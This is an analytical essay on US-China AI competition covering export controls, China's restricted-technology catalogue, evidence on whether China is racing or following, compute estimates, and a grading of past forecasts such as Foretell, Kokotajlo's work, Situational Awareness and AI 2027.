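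American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to follow a policy the state already had. Before 2018, a phone maker in Shenzhen had little reason to risk its product on an inferior Chinese chip, despite the government's plan. After Huawei lost its suppliers, companies could buy Chinese to protect themselves against the same loss.

Retaliation usually follows a particular American act, hurts American firms, and ends if Washington makes a concession. A measure meant to promote self-reliance usually leaves Chinese buyers worse off and continues through a truce. By these standards, the October 2025 controls were retaliation, whereas the chip funds and the pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia are mostly self-reliance measures. China's list of restricted technology exports is harder to classify.

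### Keeping firms and know-how at home

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Its first major overhaul in more than a decade came in August 2020 and added drones and lasers, as Leng reported in *China puts drones and laser tech on restricted export list*. It also added AI for the first time. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the new entries included technology for recommending personalised content, and they appeared three weeks after an executive order by Trump. The order targeted TikTok, whose Chinese owner depends on that technology. This looks like a response to American pressure.

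In December 2022, two months after Washington's chip rules, China published a draft of the next revision of its export-control catalogue, which relaxed some of the AI entries. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) records that the final version, a year later, cut the whole catalogue from 164 items to 134. China would hardly have shortened the catalogue then if it were mainly a weapon against the United States. In July 2025 China added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them. Countries tend to guard technology that others would want to copy, and by 2025 China had much more of it.

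Chinese regulators then turned to AI companies and began to examine Meta's late 2025 purchase of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. *AI Decrypted*, a January 2026 report from the consultancy DGA Group, described the review as part of a growing constraint on moving AI talent, models and know-how across borders. The Wall Street Journal had reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States.

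On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), set out which exports it would ban, license or approve automatically. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives more detail on the bans, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) covers the exemption for online services.

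| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI that writes and alters malicious code | Banned |
| Export core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, or of agents that serve defence | Banned |
| Export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence needed |
| Release controlled AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Use it in the company's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
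| Send a chip design to a foreign factory | Automatic licence |
| Share technology already published or open-sourced | No control |
| Let foreigners use a model through a website, app or programming interface | No control |

One part took effect at once. Until the ministry finishes the revision, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. A deal like Meta's purchase of Manus could fall under the last condition if the technology were in China. Registration is a lighter burden than a licence. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

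Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that the revision was routine and not directed at any country. The largest addition of AI technologies so far is hard to call routine. But the draft is poorly suited to retaliation, because its exemptions let American companies keep using Chinese models online and downloading those that are already public. The strictest rules cover hacking tools and state secrets, which most governments would want to keep from foreigners. The draft also came a month before Washington's rule on remote access, so it can't have been a reply to that.

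The exemptions also show where China still depends on other countries. It wants its designers to be able to send chips to foreign factories without delay because Chinese factories can't make enough of the best ones. It also wants Chinese companies to run data centres abroad, which the American rule of 16 November now makes difficult to equip.

The policy may become stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would be a much bigger change than anything in the October draft, because they would put secrecy ahead of winning users abroad.

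### The case that China is racing

The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, says in the interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that China has made clear it intends to dominate AI, along with space, biotechnology and other fields. He also describes Chinese laboratories as about six months behind and "nipping at our heels".

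Chinese companies are more explicit about their AI ambitions than the state is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as capable as the smartest people across most intellectual work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Observers call it a race when American laboratories announce the same ambitions.

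China also has military reasons to want advanced AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, the foreign policy scholar Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion", the policy of moving civilian technology quickly to the armed forces, and argues that the Communist Party directs private companies towards its long-term goals. If leaders in Beijing believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a permanent military advantage, they can't accept coming second. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement to restrain either.

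Chinese laboratories also take their own steps to keep up, including distillation, which American agencies accused six companies of in September 2026. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Companies that take legal and diplomatic risks to improve their models clearly care about being close to the frontier.

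Distillation is ambiguous evidence of a race, though. It can save a laboratory a great deal of computing power, which a laboratory trying to win could use for new research. But it works best for copying abilities that a stronger model already has, so a laboratory that relied mainly on distillation would be planning to finish behind the leader.

China's work on domestic chips has a similar weakness as evidence that it is racing. SMIC reported monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers at the end of September 2026, counted in eight-inch equivalents, up 10% in a year. That figure covers every generation of chip, including the simplest, so it is better evidence of industrial expansion than of a race to advanced AI. China would want its own chips even if it cared only about phones, cars and protection from the next American embargo.

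### The case that adoption comes first

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" initiative, a plan to put AI into industry, science, public services and other fields. It set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. Chinese officials have to meet measurable targets to be promoted, so these targets lead them to put a good deal of effort into adoption.

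Bequelin thinks that the image of a race hides how differently the two countries approach AI. He says American leaders talk about general intelligence and national primacy, whereas Chinese leaders treat AI as a "productive force", much as Deng Xiaoping treated technology, and as a way to monitor society. He adds that the Chinese word for "general" in AGI suggests something widely used. China also has less money to risk on AI. Its income per head is about a sixth of America's, some 300 million of its people live on less than $8.30 a day, and its companies have smaller capital markets and poorer customers.

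The argument from language is the weakest part, because companies like DeepSeek plainly mean the same thing by AGI as Americans do. The argument from money is stronger. Bequelin himself describes how many people in China welcomed DeepSeek's success as a blow to American dominance, so a preference for adoption does not rule out caring who is ahead.

There are signs that the approach is meeting its own goals. According to a Chinese government agency cited by Tao, over 700 million people in China had tried generative AI by mid-2026. Most of that use requires only a cheap model that is good enough, rather than the best in the world.

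### Kahl's argument against a single race

The best-known version of a related argument is Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. He objects to the Trump administration's picture of a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He writes that competition is splitting into several parts: the most capable models, the computing infrastructure behind them, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in machines such as robots, vehicles and weapons. An advantage in one doesn't automatically bring an advantage in another.

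Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American firms would keep the lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and do better in factories and infrastructure. He thinks sales of the H200 make this outcome more likely by giving China enough computing power to compete where it is already strong. He and Mitre had developed the idea earlier in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they counted at least five races, the last a race to the bottom that both countries should avoid.

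Kahl argues that there are several contests and that China competes hard in all of them, though people sometimes cite him as if he had shown that China isn't racing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the supposed race with China isn't a race and isn't worth running.

The main question is whether AI has a finish line, a point after which rivals can't catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it doesn't, because rivals would copy even AGI, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Segal notes, however, that if advanced models can be used to improve AI itself, the gap between leaders and followers could widen. In that case a six-month lead at the right moment might matter more than years of success in robotics, and competition at the frontier would be the only contest that counted.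 Kahl's picture is convincing if progress stays gradual enough to copy. It is much less useful to forecasters if progress suddenly speeds up, a possibility that the past year of AI research makes difficult to dismiss.

### Spending, computing power and models compared

The two countries differ most in how much they spend. Stanford HAI's 2026 index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out much of what state funds and local governments spend, so the true ratio is lower. But the gap in corporate spending plans is also large. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year, mostly on data centres. Alibaba's plan of February 2025, then a record for a private Chinese company, was to spend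 about $53 billion over three years, and it has since said it will spend more.

| Measure | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 |
| Share of computing power in the world's AI clusters (Segal) | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| Share of AI computing power that each country's firms control (Kahl) | About 70% | About 10% | January 2026 |
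| Notable new models (Segal) | 40 | 15 | 2024 |
| Distance behind the best released models (Kahl) | None | About 6 months | November 2025 |
| Distance behind the best released models (Asia Society) | None | 2–3 months | Spring 2026 |

The two estimates of computing power imply that the United States had 5 times as much as China in May 2025 and 7 times as much in January 2026. One figure concerns clusters and the other concerns who controls the chips, so comparing them is not a reliable way to show that the gap grew by 40% in eight months. Both still suggest that the United States has several times as much. Kahl also said in November 2025 that the best Chinese-made chips were 60–70% as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022, which puts China years behind in hardware, though only months behind in models.

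The estimates for models are even rougher. "Three months behind" means that China's best model today does about as well on tests as the best American model did three months ago. The estimate depends on which tests are used, and it leaves out models that American laboratories use internally but haven't released, so the real gap may be larger.

Asia Society says the gap was once 12 to 14 months and shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. It concludes that denying China chips doesn't preserve an American lead, but the shrinking gap doesn't show this. Chinese laboratories had stocks of older chips, rented computing power abroad, and distilled American models, and they might have caught up sooner without the controls. The trend may also be changing, as CNBC reported in late November 2026 that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts against distillation could widen the gap through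 2027.

### How to tell a racer from a close follower

A country that is racing but slightly behind looks much like one that is following closely on purpose, because both release good models a few months after the leader. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to look for choices that only one of them would make.

| What to watch | If China is racing | If China is following closely |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | The state pools them for one or two huge training runs | Many firms share them, largely to serve users |
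| American chips on offer | Firms buy as many as Washington allows | Officials limit purchases to protect Chinese suppliers |
| The best Chinese models | Kept secret, or closed to foreigners | Released openly within months |
| New abilities | Some appear in China first | Nearly all appear in the United States first |
| American firms succeed in blocking distillation | China's lag changes little | The lag grows |

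On present evidence, China looks more like a follower than a racer. Officials held back H200 purchases for months, leading companies still publish their models, and the October draft makes publishing easy. The strongest evidence that China is racing is the stated aims of Chinese company heads and the July discussions about closing off the best models. A reasonable reading is that several companies would race if they could, and that the government hasn't made racing its priority but wants to stay close enough to decide to race later.

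The last test in the table will be hard to apply in 2027. If China's lag grows after American companies make distillation harder, the cause could be that Chinese laboratories depended on distillation, or that Nvidia stopped shipping chips and BIS restricted remote access in the same month. A forecaster could partly separate these causes by checking which abilities fall behind. A chip shortage should hurt the largest training runs most, whereas losing distillation should hurt the skills Chinese laboratories had been copying, such as coding.

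### What American restrictions reveal about Chinese aims

Heavy US controls are weak evidence that China is racing, because Washington might well have imposed them even if China were only following. American officials also worry about weapons and surveillance, and they can't be sure what Chinese leaders intend. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that China's leaders are racing to the frontier. Suppose also that American officials would have imposed something like the present controls with probability 0.9 if China were racing and 0.8 if it were only following. The controls then multiply the odds of a race by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 40% to 43%. A forecaster who treated the controls as three times as likely in a race as otherwise would raise it to 67%.

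The smaller update seems closer to the truth, because much of Washington's belief in a race came from ideas about the technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT appeared, American officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Anyone who believes this will want to slow China down whether or not China is trying to build AGI.

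American controls push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and the Chinese government to subsidise them. A forecaster who treats the controls and the subsidies as separate evidence that China is racing counts one American decision twice.

A forecaster who wrongly assumes a race will expect China to put its scarce chips into one enormous training run, and will underestimate how many go to running chatbots and factory software. The forecaster will also expect China to keep advancing at full speed if American laboratories pause. But a follower that depends on American models and published methods would slow down too, though perhaps not for long.

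China's restraint may be a choice, or it may only reflect a shortage of chips, so it might not last if China had more of them. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, also rejects the idea of a finish line, but he warns that China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". A forecaster who expects American controls to loosen, or Chinese chip factories to catch up, should therefore think China is more likely to be truly racing in 2029 than in 2027.

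## How earlier forecasts of the relationship turned out

Several past forecasts of US and Chinese intentions are now old enough to check. Some expected relations to improve just before they worsened. Others predicted the right event but in the wrong year. A forecast can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reasons, an error that is easy to overlook until someone uses the forecast to predict what happens next.

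### Foretell's three worlds for 2025

In June 2020 the Georgetown research centre CSET launched Foretell, a project that asked a crowd of volunteers to forecast trends in technology and security. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, started from two uncertainties, whether US-China tension would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would do well or badly. They described three of the four combinations:

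- "Domestic & Securitized": tension rises, the economy fails to recover from the pandemic, the two economies separate almost completely, and AI research comes to depend on defence money.
- "Virtually Integrated": tension falls, AI booms, and technology companies hire remote workers around the world.
- "Tense Economic-Security Balance": tension rises while AI booms, and American politics revolves around the conflict between selling technology and protecting it.

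Events in 2025 most resembled the third. Investment in American AI boomed, and Washington argued for months about what Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. In April, the two countries "briefly tested uncontrolled decoupling", according to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*. The truce at Busan in October fits less well, but 57% of the specialists in CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* disagreed that relations in December 2025 were more stable than a year earlier, while 26% agreed.

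Aiken and Page were wrong about why AI would boom. They expected the pandemic to get people used to driverless cars, factory robots and automated health screening. The boom came mostly from chatbots, which their scenario didn't mention.

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) broke each scenario into trends that a crowd could forecast, but attached no probabilities to the scenarios themselves. It measured tension by goods trade, extraordinary-ability visas granted to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. For each measure, a standard formula extended the past trend, and the crowd (about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students) gave its own estimate. The paper defined the "trend departure" as the difference between the two, divided by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval.

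For trade in 2021, the past trend pointed to $647 billion and the crowd expected $505 billion. Dividing the $142 billion difference by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a trend departure of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. The other three measures scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average is about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace flights a tenth would raise it to 0.8. Page and colleagues judged the two tense worlds more likely than the integrated one, based on this evidence and the crowd's expectation that the Pentagon would spend more on AI.

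Page graded the first 16 forecasts himself in a March 2021 post on the Foretell blog. The crowd got the direction right on all three that measured tension. It expected $510 billion of trade in 2020, the trend pointed to $635 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The Chinese share of extraordinary-ability visas fell about twice as far below trend as the crowd expected, and American opinion of China worsened slightly more than expected. Across all 16 questions, CSET reports an average error of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the trend.

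A second version of the same post, CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, gives the crowd's error as 0.34. One version reports that the Pentagon's AI contracts rose above trend, as the crowd expected, while the other reports that they fell below it. The discrepancy matters because defence spending was half of the case for the tense worlds. Both versions caution that the sample was small and that some questions stayed open after the events they covered had begun.

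The forecasts were also graded too early to include the crowd's worst miss on China. Goods trade in 2021 was about $655 billion, so the crowd's October 2020 forecast was about $150 billion too low, while the simple trend was within $10 billion. Trade set a record in 2022, the year of the October chip rules, so anyone using trade to measure tension would have concluded that relations were improving. Foretell asked about bans on particular companies, which was how Washington restricted technology in 2020, but its list of tension measures did not include the controls that came next, which covered a whole class of goods for a whole country.

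### Khan and Page's four scenarios for chips

Saif Khan and Michael Page came closer to the eventual policy in four scenarios published by CSET in December 2020. They asked whether China could buy foreign chips and whether it could buy the foreign machines that make chips.

| | China can buy chipmaking tools | Tools restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy chips** | I. China imports chips while building its own industry | II. China stays dependent on foreign chips |
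| **Chips restricted** | III. China makes more of its own chips, many of them older types | IV. China loses access to advanced chips |

Khan and Page gave no probabilities for their scenarios, so nobody can score them as a forecast. But the grid was well chosen, because it included the policy Washington adopted in October 2022, when it restricted both advanced chips and the tools to make them (scenario IV). Under scenario II, they also foresaw that China would struggle to keep its most advanced factories running if foreign toolmakers stopped servicing the machines.

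The consequences they attached to scenario IV have held up less well. They expected China to struggle with anything beyond older chips, but SMIC went on making 7-nanometre chips. They expected world supply chains to split in two, but Chinese factories kept buying foreign tools for older generations of chips. They also thought the loss of Chinese customers would do lasting damage to American chip companies and slow innovation everywhere. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese market but grew faster than ever because demand for AI chips surged elsewhere. Their reasoning about lost revenue was sensible in 2020, when nobody in the industry could count on such demand.

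In January 2026, BIS opened the way to H200 sales but kept its limits on tools, which moved policy part of the way from scenario IV to scenario II on the grid. Khan and Page had written that scenario II would preserve American leverage, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick made much the same argument when he defended selling the H20.

The grid doesn't cover two later developments. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell, whereas all four scenarios assume that China buys what it can. Chinese firms also rented chips in other countries, which would not appear in the import figures that Khan and Page proposed tracking.

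### Forecasts that missed October 2022

Khan and Page at least treated broad controls as a serious possibility. MacroPolo (2020), a think tank that studied China's economy, assumed in October 2020 that Washington would largely keep its controls on Huawei, but that the American chip industry and allied governments would stop it from going much further on chips. Both did apply pressure, but the Biden administration went much further anyway in October 2022, before it had the support of the Dutch and Japanese governments. MacroPolo got the direction of policy wrong, though it did expect tighter limits on chipmaking tools.

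A more striking miss came in May 2022, when Politico Magazine published a prediction from a model that the CIA had used and praised. The prediction, as quoted in HotAir's *Forecasting model used by the CIA predicts a surprising turn*, was that tensions would soon "ease significantly". Biden would cut tariffs on consumer goods, Beijing would privately welcome the cuts, and new trade talks would follow. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen would push for the change, the Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, would become a key player, and both presidents would reluctantly go along.

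Five months later BIS issued the October rules, and Li lost his place in the Party leadership the same month. Biden never made the tariff cuts either. *Reducing Nuclear Risk Through Improved US-China Relations* describes him as keeping the tariffs with no sign of reducing them, and in 2024 he raised several. The central prediction of lower tariffs failed, though a generous grader could count part of the error as one of timing, since Yellen went to Beijing in July 2023 and regular economic talks resumed that year.

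The model was meant to identify who controlled policy by simulating how policymakers would influence one another. That method can work when everyone knows what the dispute is about. In May 2022, Washington was openly debating tariffs, but the chip rules were not up for negotiation with Beijing. A model of the tariff debate could have been accurate about every official's position on tariffs and still have missed the chip rules, the most important decision of the year.

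Ordinary opinion was more accurate. In *Forecasts 2022*, Kefferpütz reviewed China forecasts from several sources for MERICS, a German research institute, and expected geopolitical tension to increase. He was modest about forecasting, and opens with a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a wartime weather forecaster asked to be relieved because his forecasts were no better than guesswork. His superiors refused, saying the general knew the forecasts were no good but "needs them for planning purposes".

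### Kokotajlo's chip battle of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a little-known researcher, published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The essay describes AI's development year by year from 2022 to 2026, basing each year's guess on the one before. Its entry for 2024 describes the United States and China as being in a "full-on chip battle".

The battle began in October 2022, about two years earlier than he predicted, though he was right about the direction and, broadly, the mechanism, which was restrictions on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, lists this among the essay's few misses. Two years is a long time in AI, however. A reader who took the date literally would have expected Chinese laboratories to be free to buy Nvidia's H100 through 2023, but those sales faced a presumption of denial.

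*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most complete grading of an earlier forecast. It covers every claim about 2022 to 2024 that could count as a prediction. The evaluator spent about an hour judging these claims, mostly by intuition and occasionally with a quick search.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Actual sum | Evaluator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
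| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

Two of the evaluator's totals are one lower than the sum of the yearly figures. A commenter suggested that the overall total should be 37, but the yearly figures add up to 35. The evaluator's text also mentions 33 predictions, which is what the uncorrected totals add up to, so the error may be in the yearly figures instead. Either way, more than half of the predictions were right. The share that were right fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's.

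The claims about China were among the harder ones to grade. In the 2024 chapter, Communist Party leaders privately bring forward their timetable for annexing Taiwan, which no outsider could confirm or rule out. Kokotajlo also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage that year. The evaluator counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced kind. Overall, the evaluator thought the technical predictions had done better than those about society.

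Kokotajlo's method may explain why. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. This works quite well for language models, because developers can often see a model's next use from what it already does. Government policy offers fewer obvious next steps. By August 2021 Washington had already restricted Huawei and SMIC, so wider controls were foreseeable, but he could not have predicted from those cases whether the controls would come in one year or three.

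Neither grading was fully independent. The evaluator changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, though Lifland did not check or endorse all of them. Collier graded the essay in conversation with Kokotajlo, who readily admitted mistakes, especially his expectation that AI propaganda would be much more important by 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's race

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected more hostility than the next eighteen months brought, whereas the forecasters who failed to predict the US chip export controls of October 2022 had expected too little.

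In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete for it. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he thought were good enough. In a decade, China had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. He also thought China could steal the algorithms, because American laboratories had poor security. He called the export controls "incredibly prescient" and an early arms-control treaty "fanciful".

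*Situational Awareness* predicted that the American government would respond as it had to earlier emergencies, slowly at first and then very quickly. Its chapter "IV. The Project" said that "one way or another, the USG [US government] will be at the helm" and that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. The chapter predicted that this would happen in 2027 or 2028.

So far neither government has behaved as if it were in an all-out race. Beijing slowed purchases of American chips. Washington licensed the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in early 2026, each time for a share of the revenue. Bresnick (2026) wrote in June, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, that the Trump administration was less aggressive towards Chinese technology than Biden's had been, and that fear of losing rare earths had pushed it into a "tech détente". Aschenbrenner was therefore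 wrong about the direction of policy in 2025.

His claim about China should be judged somewhat leniently, because he wrote that "we need to operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. A government can sensibly plan for a danger it thinks has a 30% chance of happening, and it hasn't made a mistake if the danger doesn't appear. But most readers took the essay as a prediction, and he gave no probability that would show whether he meant it as one.

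Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's essay against evidence up to 21 May 2026. He found good support for most of the claims about computing and energy, such as the shortage of electricity for data centres. Most of the political claims had not come true, or the opposite had happened. For example, Aschenbrenner had warned against building the key data centres in the Gulf, but Washington authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies there. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

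Dubach's assessment is already slightly out of date. Dubach counted looser export controls against Aschenbrenner, which was fair in May, but in November BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. If Washington keeps tightening controls through 2028, Aschenbrenner's error will look more like one of timing.

Claude, an AI model, wrote most of another review, from March 2026, using web searches. A human supplied the prompts and the framing, and a second model criticised the drafts. A reader soon objected that the review had neglected the US-China race, which was central to the essay, and the reviewer agreed and added a section. Others pointed out that China's AI companies had become more competitive even though there was little sign of a state-led rush to build larger models. The first version shows how much a scorecard depends on which claims the grader chooses, since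 a grader can mark every claim correctly and still leave out the assumption on which the whole argument rests.

### AI 2027 and China's computing power

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, despite stealing American methods and finished models.

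The AI Futures Project explained the assumptions behind that lag in a separate post. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to last through 2027. That gives the United States five times as much compute as China, but the race in the scenario is close because it depends on how much compute a single project can use. From 2026 the Chinese government pools its companies' chips until one national project has 10% of the world's compute. American chips remain divided among companies, so the leading one has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

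The size of the American lead in compute depends heavily on whether China pools its chips. If the chips stay scattered and the biggest Chinese company holds a fifth of the country's share, or 3% of the world total, the leading American company would have five to seven times as much compute as its nearest Chinese rival. The 3% is an invented figure, though the project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1%.

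| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US has 75% of AI compute and China 15% | About right. One estimate for January 2026 has 70% and 10% |
| China starts to pool its chips in 2026 | No public sign of it |
| China trails by 3–6 months | Estimates run from 2 to 8 months |
| China keeps up by stealing secrets and models | US agencies accuse Chinese firms of distillation |

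The forecast shares have held up well. The May 2025 estimate of 75% for the US and 15% for China may rest on the same data as the project's own check, a count of over 500 AI supercomputers, so it is not much of an independent test. The later estimate gives China a smaller share. H200 sales are unlikely to have changed the shares much. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to October was a little over 1% of what four American companies planned to invest in an average quarter of 2026, mostly in data centres. David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that China's best AI chips are falling further behind.

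The evidence for pooling is much weaker. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and other developers were still dealing with the government as separate companies in the second half of 2026. A secret national project is possible, and the scenario doesn't have the pooling near completion until 2027, so it may still happen, only later than forecast. But there would probably be some sign of it by now, since moving most of a country's AI chips into one programme would leave many companies short of chips.

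The forecast of China's lag behind the United States is harder to judge. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans* cites a US government study that puts DeepSeek's fourth main model eight months behind the American frontier. Other estimates from the past year were two to three months and about six months. The scenario's range falls in the middle of these estimates, but apparently for the wrong reasons. In the scenario, China keeps up through centralisation and espionage, whereas in reality it has kept up through scattered companies, some of which distil American models, according to American agencies. The difference will matter if American companies find a way to block distillation, because a scattered industry would have less compute to fall back on than a pooled national project.

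The AI Futures Project called its assumptions about Washington conservative because it assumed that enforcement would stay poor. It assumed that Chinese companies would get American chips through loopholes and smuggling, and in 2026 some of them bought the H200 from Nvidia with BIS's permission. The project's post discusses lax enforcement, strict enforcement and a treaty with Beijing, but not the possibility that a president would license such sales and take a percentage.

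Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in a post of 12 February 2026 listed by the AI Futures Project. The scenario has China pooling its chips in 2026, so their grading does not cover that prediction. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that some of the forecasters have also moved their typical date for superintelligence into the 2030s. That weakens the scenario's conclusions about China, because the project agreed from the start that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came that late. The Taiwan essay adds that a longer wait leaves more time for a war unrelated to AI, while most AI forecasts assume that any conflict with China would be about AI.

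### What a handful of cases can show about bias

The table shows which way each forecast leaned. "Too low" means that its author expected less hostility than the following years brought.

| Forecast | Hostility expected | Main error | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2020 | Too low | Direction | No formal grading |
| Foretell crowd, 2020 | Mixed | Mechanism | Page, its co-author |
| Khan and Page, 2020 | No probabilities | Mechanism | No formal grading |
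| Politico model, 2022 | Too low | Direction | No formal grading |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Too low until 2024 | Timing | An evaluator, with advice from a colleague of his; Collier, with Kokotajlo |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Too high so far | Direction | Dubach; Claude |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Too high so far | Mechanism | Its authors, for 2025 only |

Of the five forecasts that leaned clearly one way, three expected too little hostility and two expected too much. A fair coin tossed five times splits three to two more than 60% of the time. If these five were a random sample, the true share of forecasts that underestimate hostility could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These results therefore don't show that forecasters are naive about China or alarmist.

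There seems to be a pattern by date. The three forecasts that leaned low come from 2020 to 2022, before policy tightened sharply, and the two that leaned high come from 2024 and 2025, before or during the loosening. Perhaps forecasters project the policy of their own day. If so, forecasts written after November 2026 are likely to lean high again. But three lows and two highs would fall into that order by chance one time in ten, and a pattern found after looking at the cases deserves less trust than one predicted beforehand.

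The sample isn't random either. The Politico forecast attracted attention because it was surprising, and surprising forecasts are wrong more often than others. People reread Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true, while hundreds of other predictions from 2021 have gone ungraded. Some of the forecasts also share an author. Page co-wrote both of the CSET forecasts, and Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of the others.

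Another problem, and not only in the United States, is that forecasters grade their own predictions. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) reports that Yan, a prominent scholar of international relations in Beijing, reviewed his predictions for the decade to 2023 and found them 82.3% accurate. He may be right, but an author who grades his own work decides both what counted as a prediction and whether it came true. Experts might not be much better at grading one another. War on the Rocks' *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* argues that historical events are too unlike each other to teach clear lessons, which is one reason why expertise helps so little in forecasting them.

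The mechanism errors are more informative, because a single omitted possibility can spoil a scenario, and a reader can spot the omission without statistics. Foretell had no measure for a country-wide control. Khan and Page left out the possibility that China would decline to buy, and the AI Futures Project left out the possibility that Washington would license chips for revenue. In each case the forecasters had thought hard about how much one government would restrict but too little about what else either government might do. A forecaster can check a new scenario for that kind of gap before seeing how it turns out.

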